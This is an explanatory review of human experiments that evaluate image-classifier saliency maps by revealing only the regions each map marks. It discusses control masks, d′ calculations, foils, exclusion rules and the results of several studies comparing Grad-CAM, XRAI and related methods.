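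That figure doesn't apply directly to people. The network trained on a large set of masks and could learn any regular difference between categories, whereas participants in the 2021 experiment had only a few trials each. But people already know the outlines of boats and dogs, so they need no training to use a hole with a recognisable shape. Any benefit from the shape would still be specific to the image, because the shape came from that image's map, but it wouldn't show that people could use the content inside the hole.

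Masks can also suggest a wrong answer. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, built masks to make a network favour labels it had rejected. For a picture of a bird, the network originally gave "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001. With a mask made to favour "frog", that probability averaged about 0.71 as the revealed area grew from almost nothing to the whole picture. The visible pixels all came from the bird picture, and the rest were grey. The method included a penalty that favours smooth masks, so smoothness is only a partial remedy. An incorrect mask from an ordinary saliency map may mislead by accident. A boat-shaped hole over a photograph of a dog could lead people to choose "boat", which would lower their scores with incorrect masks and exaggerate the benefit of correct ones.

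Rotating the incorrect masks reduces the risk that their outlines mislead people, since an upside-down boat is harder to name. It doesn't help with round objects, which look much the same at any angle, or when the random rotation is small. The correct masks stay upright, so their outlines can still help people name the object.

A direct check would be to show people the masks without the photographs and have them choose from the same captions. The openings could contain plain grey or texture from an unrelated picture. If people did better than chance, the difference between correct and incorrect masks would overstate how much the visible content helped.

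Another approach is to make the edge of the mask harder to see. Rong and colleagues replaced each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four neighbours that share a side with the pixel each had a weight of 1/6, and the four at its corners each had a weight of 1/12. They found that this made tests on networks more consistent. Attribution methods should rank similarly whether the most important or the least important pixels are removed first. For retrained networks on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a fixed fill and 0.61 with the averaged fill. *ROAD*, as they called the procedure, did no better than simple baselines when *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* extended the comparison to more varied networks and datasets. The procedure may also suit people less well, because they might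 mistake the smooth filling for part of the photograph.

### Grey photographs and black filling

Greying the photographs kept people from relying on colour, but AlexNet's map may mark a region because of its colour. An orange lifebuoy, for example, might be strong evidence of a boat for the network but look like an ordinary ring once it is grey. People may then fail to recognise the photograph because it lacks colour, even if the map correctly showed what the network used. Greying affects both masks, so it doesn't favour the correct one, but it may reduce the correct mask's advantage when the map marks colourful regions.

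The colour used to cover the hidden area matters too. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, drew evenly spaced horizontal stripes over 80 photographs, covering about half of the area. The stripes were black, a colour from the object, or a colour from the scene around it. People saw a striped photograph for 150 milliseconds, then a patterned screen, then an uncovered photograph for 150 milliseconds. They judged whether both photographs showed the same kind of object, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

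| Stripes | Accuracy of 165 people |
|---|---|
| None | 93.0% |
| Black | 87.4% |
| Object colour | 87.1% |
| Scene colour | 85.5% |

All three colours reduced accuracy compared with the uncovered photographs. King and colleagues conclude that colours from the picture interfere more than black does, but after correction for multiple comparisons this holds only for scene colours (p = 0.03). Object colours were not significantly worse than black (p = 0.74), and the difference between object and scene colours was uncertain (p = 0.09).

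Older convolutional networks, the family that includes AlexNet, showed the opposite pattern, doing worst with black stripes and best with scene colours. A black filling may therefore be relatively easy for people and hard for such a network, which complicates any experiment that shows both the same masked pictures. Most of the transformers, a newer kind of network, followed the human pattern, although the differences were small.

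The correct and incorrect masks both use black filling, so the black alone can't produce a benefit for the correct mask. It can change the size of the benefit, because black makes the mask's outline obvious on a bright lake but blends into the shadows in a night scene. Filling with a colour from the scene hides the outline better but camouflages the object. Another option is a phase-scrambled background, which keeps some of a picture's overall visual character but destroys its shapes.

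The stripes also show that the revealed area is a poor measure of difficulty. People still scored about 87% with half of the picture covered, probably because narrow stripes leave a little of everything visible. One large black patch of the same total area could hide the whole boat.

### Other masks to compare with

Langlois and colleagues report no control masks other than the incorrect ones. Four alternatives would help to exclude explanations that their comparison leaves open.

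| Control mask | How to make it | What it can test | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random patches | Open randomly placed patches until they add up to the same area | Whether the map beats openings placed without regard to the picture | Sharp-edged patches don't look like a saliency mask |
| Centred blob | Make one round opening in the middle of every photograph | Whether the map does more than mark the centre | Easy to beat if the subjects are off centre |
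| Least salient regions | Open the lowest-scoring part of the same map | Whether high-scoring regions help people more than low-scoring ones | Easy to beat if those regions are blank sky or wall |
| Object outline | Open an area that somebody has traced around the object | How the map compares with showing the object itself | The shape may give away the answer |

Random patches avoid the selection problem. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) points out, for tests on networks, that a mask can't carry any information about the class if it is chosen independently of the picture's content and class. An incorrect mask doesn't fully meet this condition, because the cutoff compares it with the correct mask, so its position depends on the photograph. Random patches overlap the correct region by exactly p on average. Their size needs care, because people coped well with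 narrow stripes. Researchers could make the patches by blurring random noise and then thresholding it, with enough blur to make the openings about as large as those in the saliency masks. This would also remove the sharp edges.

The centred blob would be the most useful addition to the 2021 experiment because the cutoff probably favoured incorrect masks that reveal areas near the edges. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, a circle that reveals half of the area is about 179 pixels across, large enough to show most centred subjects. The circle's shape can't hint at the subject because it is the same for every photograph. If people recognised photographs as well through the circle as through the correct masks, there would be little reason to think the maps find anything beyond the middle of the photograph.

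A mask that reveals only the least salient regions is the extreme case of a negatively correlated mask. When each mask reveals 50% of the image, the incorrect mask doesn't overlap the correct one, so the contrast between them is as large as possible. The two masks also share a boundary, which partly controls for outline, since people can recognise a black boat shape as well as a boat-shaped hole. For a fair comparison, both masks should show or hide each pixel completely, because multiplying the photograph by the original scores would leave the low-scoring half much darker.

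An object outline works better as a reference point than as a standard the map has to exceed. Its area varies between photographs, so the experimenter would have to widen or shrink it to match the other masks. People should also recognize the object more often from an outline of the hull than from a faithful map of the classifier that relies on ripples, and that result wouldn't count against the map.

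## What do d′ and accuracy tell us?

Accuracy is the share of caption choices that are right. On a single photograph, it depends partly on how readily people choose that photograph's caption. A participant who clicks "boat" whenever she is unsure will get the boat photographs right even when she can't make them out. The main score in Langlois and colleagues' study was d′, which is meant to remove this effect.

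### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two situations apart from how readily they give a particular answer. If we consider only whether people chose the caption "boat", and not which other caption they chose instead, every trial falls into one of four cells.

| | Chose "boat" | Chose another caption |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a boat | Hit | Miss |
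| Another photograph | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate H is the share of boat trials on which people chose "boat". The false-alarm rate F is the share of non-boat trials on which they chose "boat".

The theory assumes that each picture gives the viewer some amount of evidence for a boat, and that this amount varies from trial to trial along a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve is centred on 0 when there is no boat and on d′ when there is one. The viewer chooses "boat" if the evidence exceeds a threshold k. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

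F = Φ(−k) and H = Φ(d′ − k).

Applying z, the inverse of Φ, gives z(F) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

A viewer who lowers her threshold gets more hits and more false alarms, but her d′ stays the same. If she can't distinguish boats from other pictures, H equals F and d′ is 0.

The threshold for saying "yes" is also informative. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Automated Identity Masking (AIM) Methods with Human Perception*, Orsten-Hooge, Baragchizadeh and colleagues (2019) had 160 students study photographs of drivers' faces and then say whether they recognised the drivers in 41 short videos. For most of the students, an algorithm had disguised the faces. Average d′ was 1.11 without a disguise and between 0.16 and 0.59 with one. The researchers also calculated bias, C = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is positive when people are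 reluctant to say "yes". It was positive in every condition, so the students tended to say "no" when unsure. This lowers the hit rate, so hit rates alone would have made the disguises look more effective than they were.

### An example with ten labels

Suppose people choose from ten captions and are right on 80% of trials with correct masks and 50% with incorrect ones. If they spread their errors evenly over the nine wrong captions, the false-alarm rate for "boat" is 0.20/9, or 0.022, with correct masks and 0.50/9, or 0.056, with incorrect ones.

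| Case | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct mask, errors spread evenly | 0.80 | 0.022 | 2.85 |
| Incorrect mask, errors spread evenly | 0.50 | 0.056 | 1.59 |
| Correct mask, "boat" overused | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 |

In the last row people still recognise 80% of the boat photographs, but they also choose "boat" for 10% of the other photographs, so some of their hits are probably guesses. Accuracy on the boat photographs hasn't changed, but d′ falls from 2.85 to 2.12.

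Which of two attribution methods helps people more can also depend on whether the benefit is measured in accuracy or d′. Suppose that switching from the incorrect to the correct mask raises accuracy from 50% to 80% for one method and from 70% to 95% for another. The first method has the larger benefit in accuracy, 30 points against 25. But with ten labels and evenly spread errors, the second has the larger benefit in d′, 1.83 against 1.26, because z stretches differences near 0 and 1. This matters for the interaction that Langlois and colleagues reported, because they tested it on d′. An interaction is more convincing if it appears in both scores.

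### Choosing the best of several captions

The calculation above treats "boat" as a yes-or-no question. In a forced choice, people compare all the captions and pick the one that fits best. The usual model gives the right caption evidence centred on d′ and each of the m − 1 foils evidence centred on 0, all independent and with a standard deviation of 1. If the evidence for the right caption is x, a given foil falls below it with probability Φ(x), and all of them do with probability Φ(x)^(m−1). Averaging over x gives

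P(correct) = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx,

where φ is the normal density. The documentation for a statistical function, psyphy's *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice*, describes the same derivation. With two options the equation reduces to d′ = √2 × z(P). With more, a computer has to solve it numerically, or researchers can look up the answer in a table such as the one that Hacker and Ratcliff (1979) published in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*.

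The two calculations give different numbers for the same choices. In a forced choice, the evidence for "boat" has to be stronger than the evidence for every other caption. The strongest competing caption changes from trial to trial, so there is no fixed threshold k. The table shows both versions of d′ for people who are right 80% of the time and spread their errors evenly.

| Captions offered | Accuracy from guessing | d′, one label against the rest | d′, m-way forced choice |
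|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.68 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 25% | 2.34 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.85 | 2.46 |
| 25 | 4% | 3.24 | 2.89 |

For 50% accuracy with ten captions, the m-way value is 1.47, compared with 1.59 in the earlier example. Langlois and colleagues used the one-against-the-rest version, which suits their purpose because it gives each photograph its own score and allows for overused captions. The m-way formula assumes that people have no favourite captions. Their scores aren't comparable with m-way scores from another study, or with scores from a task with a different number of captions.

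The *Appendix to "Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity"* calls the task "nAFC", short for n-alternative forced choice, but doesn't give n, the number of captions offered. The README of the code repository, *neurips attention*, doesn't describe the captions or the participants' answers. Ten is a natural guess, because each session had ten photographs from ten different categories. The list could also have included captions for all 25 photographs, some of which probably shared a caption. A very short list is less likely, because the researchers excluded people with accuracy below 15%, and someone guessing among four captions would average 25%.

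Not knowing n makes the level of the scores hard to interpret, but we can still compare the masks as long as both had the same list. However, if the ten captions matched the ten photographs, an attentive participant could rule out captions she had already used. Someone who was sure of the five correctly masked photographs would have only five captions left for the others, so her guesses would be right 20% of the time rather than 10%. That would reduce the measured benefit of the correct mask.

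### How foils set the difficulty

Neither version of d′ corrects for how plausible the foils are. If a mask reveals only a strip of water, a participant can choose "boat" when the other options are "dog", "kitchen" and "street", but not with any confidence when they also include "lake", "beach" and "pier".

A dispute about adversarial images, which are designed to make a network give a label that seems wrong to people, shows how much this matters. Some of these images look like abstract patterns, yet a network confidently labels them as objects. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess which label the machine had given. Choosing between the machine's label and one taken at random from another image in the set, people picked the machine's label 74% of the time. Because a random foil might be too easy, Zhou and Firestone also ran versions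 in which the foil was the machine's second choice, or in which people chose from 48 labels. Agreement was still better than chance, and they concluded that people have some insight into how machines classify such images.

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers countered that the agreement was weak, varied greatly between images, and depended on the design of the task. Agreement fell sharply when they replaced random foils with labels that also fitted the look of the image. For some other well-known kinds of adversarial image, they found no agreement.

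Part of the disagreement is about how to describe the same level of performance. In a two-way choice, 74% corresponds to a d′ of 0.91. Putting that value into the m-way formula with 48 equally plausible labels gives an accuracy of about 12%, against 2% from guessing. One could call this "six times better than chance" or "wrong in almost nine cases out of ten". Plausible foils have a separate effect, which changing the scale does not remove. If people can match a golden, speckled pattern to "bagel" when the alternative is "fire engine", but not when it is "pretzel", they have noticed its colour and texture without recognising a bagel.

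The foils in the 2021 masking task were probably fairly easy, because no session contained two photographs of the same category. Success means that people could tell a boat from, say, a dog or a house. AlexNet had to choose among 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog, so a participant's accuracy can't be compared directly with the network's. Researchers who want to know what people recognised could publish how often each caption was chosen for each photograph, or let participants type their own answers. Müller and colleagues instead gave people both easy and hard sets of labels.

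### What display time adds

Showing each picture briefly keeps the task from becoming too easy. If people could study every masked photograph for a minute, they might recognise nearly all of them under either mask, and the benefit would disappear. About 200 milliseconds also leaves them little time to move their eyes, so they mostly have to rely on a single glance.

People can keep thinking about a picture after it disappears, however, unless something else interrupts them. *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* (Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2017) measured how much this helps. Participants saw parts of 325 objects for 25 to 150 milliseconds, followed by either a grey screen or a noise pattern (a "backward mask"). They classified each object as an animal, chair, face, fruit or vehicle, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. With the grey screen, accuracy was 80% when about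 35% of the object was visible, and still 59% when about 10% was visible. Longer displays helped only a little.

The noise pattern made recognition of partial objects much worse at display times up to 100 milliseconds. It impaired recognition of whole objects only at the shortest times. Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that the brain needs extra processing to fill in what is missing, and that the noise interrupts this processing.

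Langlois and colleagues describe no noise pattern after their photographs, so their participants probably had time to infer the hidden parts. AlexNet passes information through its layers once and has no comparable process. When Tang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on AlexNet's internal features, using only whole objects, it did worse than people whenever less than 40% of an object was visible. People may therefore recognise a boat from fragments that wouldn't be enough for the network. Adding a noise pattern after each photograph would limit participants to faster processing, which may be more like AlexNet's. Varying the display time would show whether the benefit of the correct mask depends on the extra processing time.

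### When a rate is 0 or 1

If everybody recognises the boat, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. If nobody chooses "boat" by mistake, F is 0 and z(F) is negative infinity. Researchers usually deal with this in one of two ways.

The 1/(2N) rule changes only the extreme rates. It replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N) and a rate of 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials behind that rate. Orsten-Hooge and colleagues applied it to perfect hit rates and to false-alarm rates of zero. The log-linear rule adds 0.5 to all four cells of the table, whether or not any of them is empty, so that

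H = (hits + 0.5)/(boat trials + 1) and F = (false alarms + 0.5)/(other trials + 1).

Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values of d'*, compared the two rules in simulations. The log-linear rule was less biased and always underestimated d′, while the 1/(2N) rule could overestimate or underestimate it. The best correction also depends on how error is measured. *Estimating sensitivity and bias in a yes/no task* uses mean squared error, which includes random scatter as well as bias, and favours a "1/N" rule and an adaptive version of the log-linear rule.

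The choice of correction matters most when there are few trials. In the 2021 task, one participant has five correctly masked trials, one showing a boat and four showing other things. If she gets them all right, the 1/(2N) rule gives H = 0.5, F = 0.125 and a d′ of 1.15. For the same answers, the log-linear rule gives H = 0.75, F = 0.1 and a d′ of 1.96. With 240 boat trials and 960 others, again without error, both rules give a d′ of about 6.1.

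### Pooling answers across people

One reason to combine participants' answers is that each person may complete only a few trials. In the 2021 task, the researchers calculated d′ for each photograph and type of mask from all participants' combined answers. Each hit rate came from roughly 240 trials, so extreme values should be uncommon. The appendix mentions no correction for them.

Pooling participants' responses distorts d′ if people differ in how readily they choose a caption. Suppose two participants both have a d′ of 2 for "boat". One chooses it readily, with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. The other is more cautious, with a hit rate of 16% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Their pooled rates are 50% and 8%, which give a d′ of only 1.41. Differences in ability also distort the pooled d′.

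This distortion affects both masks, but perhaps not equally. People guess more often under incorrect masks, so their caption preferences probably matter more there. A statistical model that estimates each person's sensitivity and caption preferences together would handle this better than simple pooling, though ten trials per session provide little information about each person.

### Dropping people with low scores

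Langlois and colleagues excluded participants with accuracy below 15%. They explain in the appendix that they did this to reduce the problem of negative d′ values, which occur when people choose a caption more often for the wrong photographs than for the right one.

Since there were ten trials, the rule removes anyone with no right answers or just one. It is a poor filter for people who weren't paying attention. If there were ten captions, the probability that a pure guesser gets at least two right is

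1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.26.

About 26% of pure guessers would therefore stay in the data. With five captions it would be 62%, and with 25 captions 6%.

When true sensitivity is close to zero, random error will make a few values of d′ negative. Removing the people who contribute most to these values raises the average of the remaining scores, because the guessers who stay are the ones who got lucky. With ten captions to choose from, they average 23% accuracy rather than 10%, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.64 even though they saw nothing.

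Dropping participants who got fewer than two right can't by itself produce a benefit for the correct mask. The rule uses a participant's total over both masks, so the lucky guessers do equally well with each. But it can enlarge an existing benefit. Suppose honest participants recognise 40% of photographs with correct masks and 10% with incorrect ones. About 22% of these participants would get fewer than two right and be dropped. Accuracy among the rest would average 47.6% and 12.2%, so the benefit would rise from 30 points to about 35. Real guessers dilute the benefit, but removing some of them reduces this dilution. Without knowing how many people guessed, we can't tell which effect was larger.

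A better rule would be to mix in a few unmasked photographs, which anyone paying attention should recognise, and exclude people who miss them. Answers to the masked photographs would then not affect who is excluded. Reporting the results with and without exclusions would also show how much they depend on the rule.

### Counting people, photographs and sessions

A significance test needs a unit of analysis, which is what researchers treat as one independent observation. The 12,000 trials for each kind of map are not independent, because 240 people who see the same boat through the same hole tend to succeed or fail together.

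An analysis with participants as the unit tests whether other people would benefit from these masks on these photographs, while one with photographs as the unit tests whether similar people would benefit on other photographs. A claim about an attribution method needs the second analysis, because the method is supposed to work on untested photographs. Suppose the benefit varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The standard error of the average benefit is then at least 20/√25, or 4 points, with 25 photographs and at least 2 points with 100, however many people take part.

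Ideally, the analysis would use a mixed-effects model, which lets the benefit vary both from person to person and from photograph to photograph. Such a model can also account for workers who completed several sessions, provided the researchers keep each worker's identifier. Without identifiers, a worker who completed 20 sessions counts as 20 people, and the analysis understates the uncertainty.

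## Do other experiments that show people only the marked regions agree?

Several other groups have hidden most of a picture and asked people what the rest shows. Like Langlois and colleagues, they found that people recognise more through some maps than others, but their results differ on which attribution method works best. Guided backpropagation did better than Grad-CAM in the 2021 experiment. Grad-CAM came first in a larger comparison published the same year, and in a third study its rank depended on whether the pictures showed single objects or rooms.

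### Recognising a scene from 5% of the picture

Müller and colleagues ran the most detailed of these studies. They took 60 photographs from Places365, a collection of scenes in 365 categories. Twenty showed an object (a lighthouse or a windmill), twenty a room (an office or a dining room) and twenty a landscape (a desert or a wheat field). They made four versions of each photograph, keeping the most important 5% in each and blacking out the rest. They chose such a small area partly because larger segments from different sources start to look alike.

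Two of the four versions used regions that people had chosen in an earlier study, *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (2023). Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues asked people to look at the relevant parts of each scene while classifying it, and to outline the area they considered most relevant. The "gaze" and "drawing" segments combine the choices of 25 participants.

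The other two versions came from a ResNet-152, a deep convolutional network trained on Places365, one using Grad-CAM and the other XRAI. XRAI first scores each pixel by gradually blending the picture with a plain black or white one and adding up the gradients at each step. It then divides the picture into areas of similar appearance and scores each area from its pixels' scores, so it tends to mark whole surfaces.

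Participants read a label, such as "desert", for one second. They then saw a segment and pressed a key to say whether it matched the label, which it did in half of the trials. In the first experiment, the wrong labels came at random from the other five categories. In the second, the wrong label was always the most similar category, so a segment of a lighthouse could follow "windmill" but not "office". Each experiment had 24 participants, and nobody took part in both. The table gives the share of wrong answers in the first experiment, then in the second.

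| Source of the segment | Objects | Rooms | Landscapes | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 3.1%, 4.0% | 4.9%, 6.2% | 10.0%, 12.9% | 6.0%, 7.7% |
| Drawing | 4.2%, 4.2% | 4.9%, 9.0% | 12.1%, 10.4% | 7.1%, 7.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 11.9%, 15.0% | 5.4%, 6.0% | 11.3%, 15.0% | 9.5%, 12.0% |
| XRAI | 9.2%, 7.5% | 12.5%, 16.2% | 17.9%, 19.4% | 13.2%, 14.4% |

People did best overall with the segments that other people had chosen. For rooms, Grad-CAM segments were just as easy, but for objects they were much harder. With XRAI segments, people did tolerably on objects and badly on rooms. If people had no preference for either key, the second experiment's error rates for objects correspond to a d′ of about 3.5 with gaze segments, 2.9 with XRAI and 2.1 with Grad-CAM.

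The segments suggest why. Grad-CAM often uncovered the base of a lighthouse or windmill rather than the top, which distinguishes the two. Its coarse grid may be part of the reason. For a picture 224 pixels wide, a ResNet gives Grad-CAM a 7-by-7 grid, so 5% of the picture is only about two and a half cells, and an error of one cell can hide the distinguishing part. In pictures of rooms, XRAI picked out chair seats, table legs and dark computer screens, which are hard to identify on their own, whereas Grad-CAM tended to uncover the dishes on a dining table.

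In the second experiment, people also responded more slowly to rooms when shown XRAI segments, taking 1,292 milliseconds on average, compared with between 976 and 1,026 for the other three. Their extra errors with XRAI therefore didn't come from answering in a hurry.

Averaging over all the pictures hides most of this. In the second experiment, the overall error rates of Grad-CAM and XRAI didn't differ significantly, but Grad-CAM's was 7.5 percentage points higher on objects and 10.2 points lower on rooms. In a test set made up only of those two kinds of picture, XRAI would have the lower error rate if more than about 58% showed objects, and Grad-CAM would if fewer did. Researchers who tested only one kind could correctly report a clear winner for their own pictures.

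### What harder foils changed

The average error rate across the four kinds of segment rose from 9.0% to 10.5% when the wrong labels became similar to the right ones. Only the mismatching trials, which were half of the total, had changed. If people did equally well on the other half, their error rate on the changed trials rose by about three percentage points.

Müller and colleagues introduced the harder labels because participants in the first experiment had rejected nearly all the wrong labels, whatever kind of segment they saw. A person may be unable to tell that a dark square is a computer screen but can still be sure that it isn't part of a desert. With similar labels, the gap between Grad-CAM and XRAI on objects grew from 2.7 points to 7.5, and only the second gap was statistically significant. Part of the increase may be due to chance, because the two experiments had different participants.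 But wrong labels that are easy to reject can hide a real difference between methods, so researchers who find no difference should report how similar the wrong labels were to the correct ones.

### How much weight the scene results can bear

Each kind of picture had only two categories. Lighthouses and windmills are both tall buildings with distinctive tops, so they are about the worst case for a method that tends to mark the base. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that Grad-CAM might do better on objects whose parts are all equally informative.

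The experiments also had few participants. One person in the first experiment got 40% to 45% of rooms wrong for three of the four kinds of segment, while everyone else averaged under 4% errors. The researchers kept him in the data. Without him, two comparisons that fell just short of significance, Grad-CAM against drawings and Grad-CAM against XRAI, would have reached it. In both experiments, each participant saw every photograph four times, once with each kind of segment, so memory may have helped in later blocks. The researchers balanced the order of the blocks, which controls for memory better in the overall comparison between segment types than in the comparison within each kind of picture.

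Afterwards, 32 of the participants rated from 1 to 10 how well each segment depicted its category, with the correct label beside it. For objects, XRAI averaged 8.6 and Grad-CAM 6.7. For rooms, XRAI averaged 4.5 and Grad-CAM 7.2. The ratings confirm the reversal, although the raters had just done the recognition task with the same segments.

The experiments had no incorrect masks or random segments, so they rank the four sources against one another but don't show how much better any of them is than an arbitrary 5% of the picture. This matters most for landscapes, where almost any patch of sand suggests a desert.

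### A map can resemble people's choices without helping recognition

Langlois and colleagues predicted that maps closer to the human data would help people more, and their results for three kinds of map supported this. The results for the scene photographs don't fit that prediction. Grad-CAM maps resembled the human maps most for objects and least for landscapes, but in the recognition task, Grad-CAM segments were far worse than human ones for objects and not significantly worse for landscapes.

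Both results make sense given how information is spread across the picture. Two maps of a wheat field can mark entirely different patches and both show wheat. Two maps of a lighthouse can overlap heavily and differ only in whether they include the lamp. The correlation between maps misses this because it treats every location alike, so a map's correlation with human data can't replace a recognition test. The two studies don't contradict each other, because the comparison here is between kinds of picture, whereas Langlois and colleagues compared methods on the same pictures.

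People did well with segments that other people had chosen, which conflicts with Zhang and others (2019), where a network's choices helped viewers more than people's choices did. Müller and colleagues attribute the difference to how the studies obtained people's choices. Zhang's participants sorted the pieces of a scene, which led them to favour the main object, whereas the gaze and drawing segments also included much of the surroundings.

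Redundancy may also be part of the explanation. Sorting pieces by their separate importance doesn't produce the most informative set. If the first piece shows the bow of a boat, a second piece of the bow adds little, while a piece of the harbour would add more. The sorting task encourages people to choose the second piece of bow. A saliency map has the same limitation, because it gives each location its own score without accounting for what the other visible locations already show.

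### The network's answers on the same segments

Müller and colleagues also gave the segments to the ResNet-152 that the Grad-CAM and XRAI maps were meant to explain. They counted an answer as right if the correct category was among the network's top five out of 365.

| Source of the segment | Objects | Rooms | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Drawing | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
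| Grad-CAM | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| XRAI | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

They conclude that people and the network largely agreed about the two attribution methods, since both did better with XRAI on objects and with Grad-CAM on landscapes. The evidence for this is weak, because the network recognised only ten object segments with XRAI against six with Grad-CAM, and three landscape segments with Grad-CAM against none with XRAI. If the two methods were equally good on landscapes and the three successes fell at random among the 40 segments, all three would come from the same method about 23% of the time. The network recognised no rooms, the category where people found the two methods most different.

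The network could recognise rooms when it saw more of them. As the researchers raised the revealed area in steps of 5%, XRAI became the best source of room segments at about 25% of the picture, and top-five accuracy with its segments reached 90% when they covered more than 30%. XRAI had been the worst method for people at 5%, but nobody tested people at the larger sizes, so we don't know whether their ranking would also have reversed. For objects, by contrast, the network did worse with the drawing and XRAI segments as they grew beyond the object.

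The network did better with regions that people had drawn than with regions that attribution methods had selected by analyzing the network itself. The attribution methods may have missed the best evidence. The shape of the openings may also have mattered. Gaze and drawing segments showed similar content and were about equally easy for people to recognize, but the gaze segments often consisted of scattered blobs, and Müller and colleagues suspect that the many sharp edges against black interfered with the network's recognition. If so, people and networks can differ in how well they recognize an image through the same mask for reasons unrelated to what the mask reveals.

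### Uncovering the picture step by step

Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, adapted an online game called Peek-a-boom to measure how recognition changes as more of a picture is revealed. In the original game, one player uncovers small parts of a picture and another guesses what it shows. In their version, an attribution method determines which pixels to uncover. The worker first sees the 5% of pixels the method ranks highest and chooses from the right label, several random wrong ones and "I don't know". After a wrong answer or an "I don't know", more of the picture appears.

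The experiment used 300 pictures of food in 30 categories and 950 of animals in 95. Each picture had four maps of a ResNet50 network, made with Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, plus a random map for comparison. Ten workers judged each of the 6,250 combinations of picture and map, which gave 62,500 judgements from about 3,200 workers.

The score for each method is the area under a curve of accuracy against revealed area. If aᵢ is the accuracy when a share rᵢ of the picture is visible,

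AUC = Σ ½ (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁)(aᵢ + aᵢ₋₁).

A perfect curve would score close to 1. The formula weights each stretch of the curve by its width, so the range from 0% to 10% counts for only a tenth of the total, even though good and bad maps should differ most there. Suppose people recognise 80% of pictures with one method and 40% with another when 5% of the area is revealed, and the two methods do equally well once 30% is revealed. If the curves rise smoothly in between, the scores might be 0.96 and 0.92, a difference of only 0.04 despite the 40-point gap at 5%.

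People recognized both food and animals best from the regions Grad-CAM marked. The other methods ranked in much the same order for both, except that SmoothGrad and the plain gradient compared slightly differently. Lu and colleagues think Grad-CAM did best because its coarse, smooth map uncovers a connected patch. They also tried four automated scores that replace the human viewers with a classifier, and none ranked the methods in the same order as people did.

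The repeated attempts are a weakness. If the same labels stay on offer after a wrong answer, workers can rule out the ones they have tried. With four wrong labels, someone guessing blindly would be right 20% of the time on the first attempt and 40% by the second. This should affect all the methods, but it shrinks the differences between them, because workers shown a useless map would still reach full accuracy after a few tries.

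Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, had already tried gradual uncovering on a harder subject, facial expressions. Their 62 participants judged whether faces looked angry or happy, and could also answer "I don't know". They saw the faces with ten different shares of the image revealed, from 5% to 60%, always in increasing order. The maps came from the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and layerwise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the inputs. Biessmann and Refiano chose faces because a map of an ordinary photograph can look good merely by marking the object, whereas every part of an expression is in much the same place on every face.

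With 6% of the picture visible, participants named an emotion in 663 of 1,860 answers, or 36%. At 60%, everyone recognised the expression. Between 6% and 15%, people were almost twice as likely to name an emotion when the visible regions were chosen using guided backpropagation as when they were chosen using the plain gradient.

In signal detection terms, a participant who says "I don't know" less often may simply have a lower threshold for answering, without being more accurate. Biessmann and Refiano also measured accuracy and reaction time, and found that scores computed without people gave no consistent ranking of the methods and didn't predict how useful the maps were to people. Participants saw the same ten faces under all three methods, so someone who had already watched a face emerge to 60% might recognise it sooner the next time. Because the order was random, this would tend to shrink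 the differences between methods rather than favour one of them.

The network's poor accuracy is a bigger problem for drawing conclusions about the network itself. It classified about 59% of the collection's 114 angry and happy faces correctly, while answering "happy" every time would have been right for 61%. Its maps still uncovered enough for people to read the expressions, and guided backpropagation did so sooner than the gradient. That advantage can hardly come from the network's ability to tell anger from happiness. Guided backpropagation tends to bring out edges, and the edges of a mouth and eyebrows help people read an expression whether or not the network uses them.

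### What a human reference curve looks like

Fel and colleagues' rapid recognition task used masks made from human maps, so it can't rank attribution methods, but its design is useful here. Online, 199 participants decided whether each of 200 pictures showed an animal. Each picture appeared for 400 milliseconds, and participants had another 150 milliseconds to answer. The masks revealed between 1% and 100% of the important pixels, in steps that grew larger towards the top. At each step, every picture showed the same number of pixels.

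Fel and colleagues avoided several problems that affect the other experiments. Each participant saw a given picture only once, so nobody could recognise it from an earlier, clearer version. The visible part always appeared in the middle, so participants could not use its position as a clue. The researchers used phase-scrambled noise rather than black for the background, which makes the outline of the visible part less obvious.

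The result is a curve showing how quickly people's accuracy rises as more of the important region appears. Researchers can test networks on the same pictures and compare their curves with the human one. Among ordinary networks, BagNet33 matched the human curve most closely, though it classifies only 63.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly. A more accurate vision transformer used the visible features less efficiently than people did. After Fel and colleagues trained the same transformer design to produce maps like people's, its curve moved closer to the human one, although the training hadn't aimed at that.

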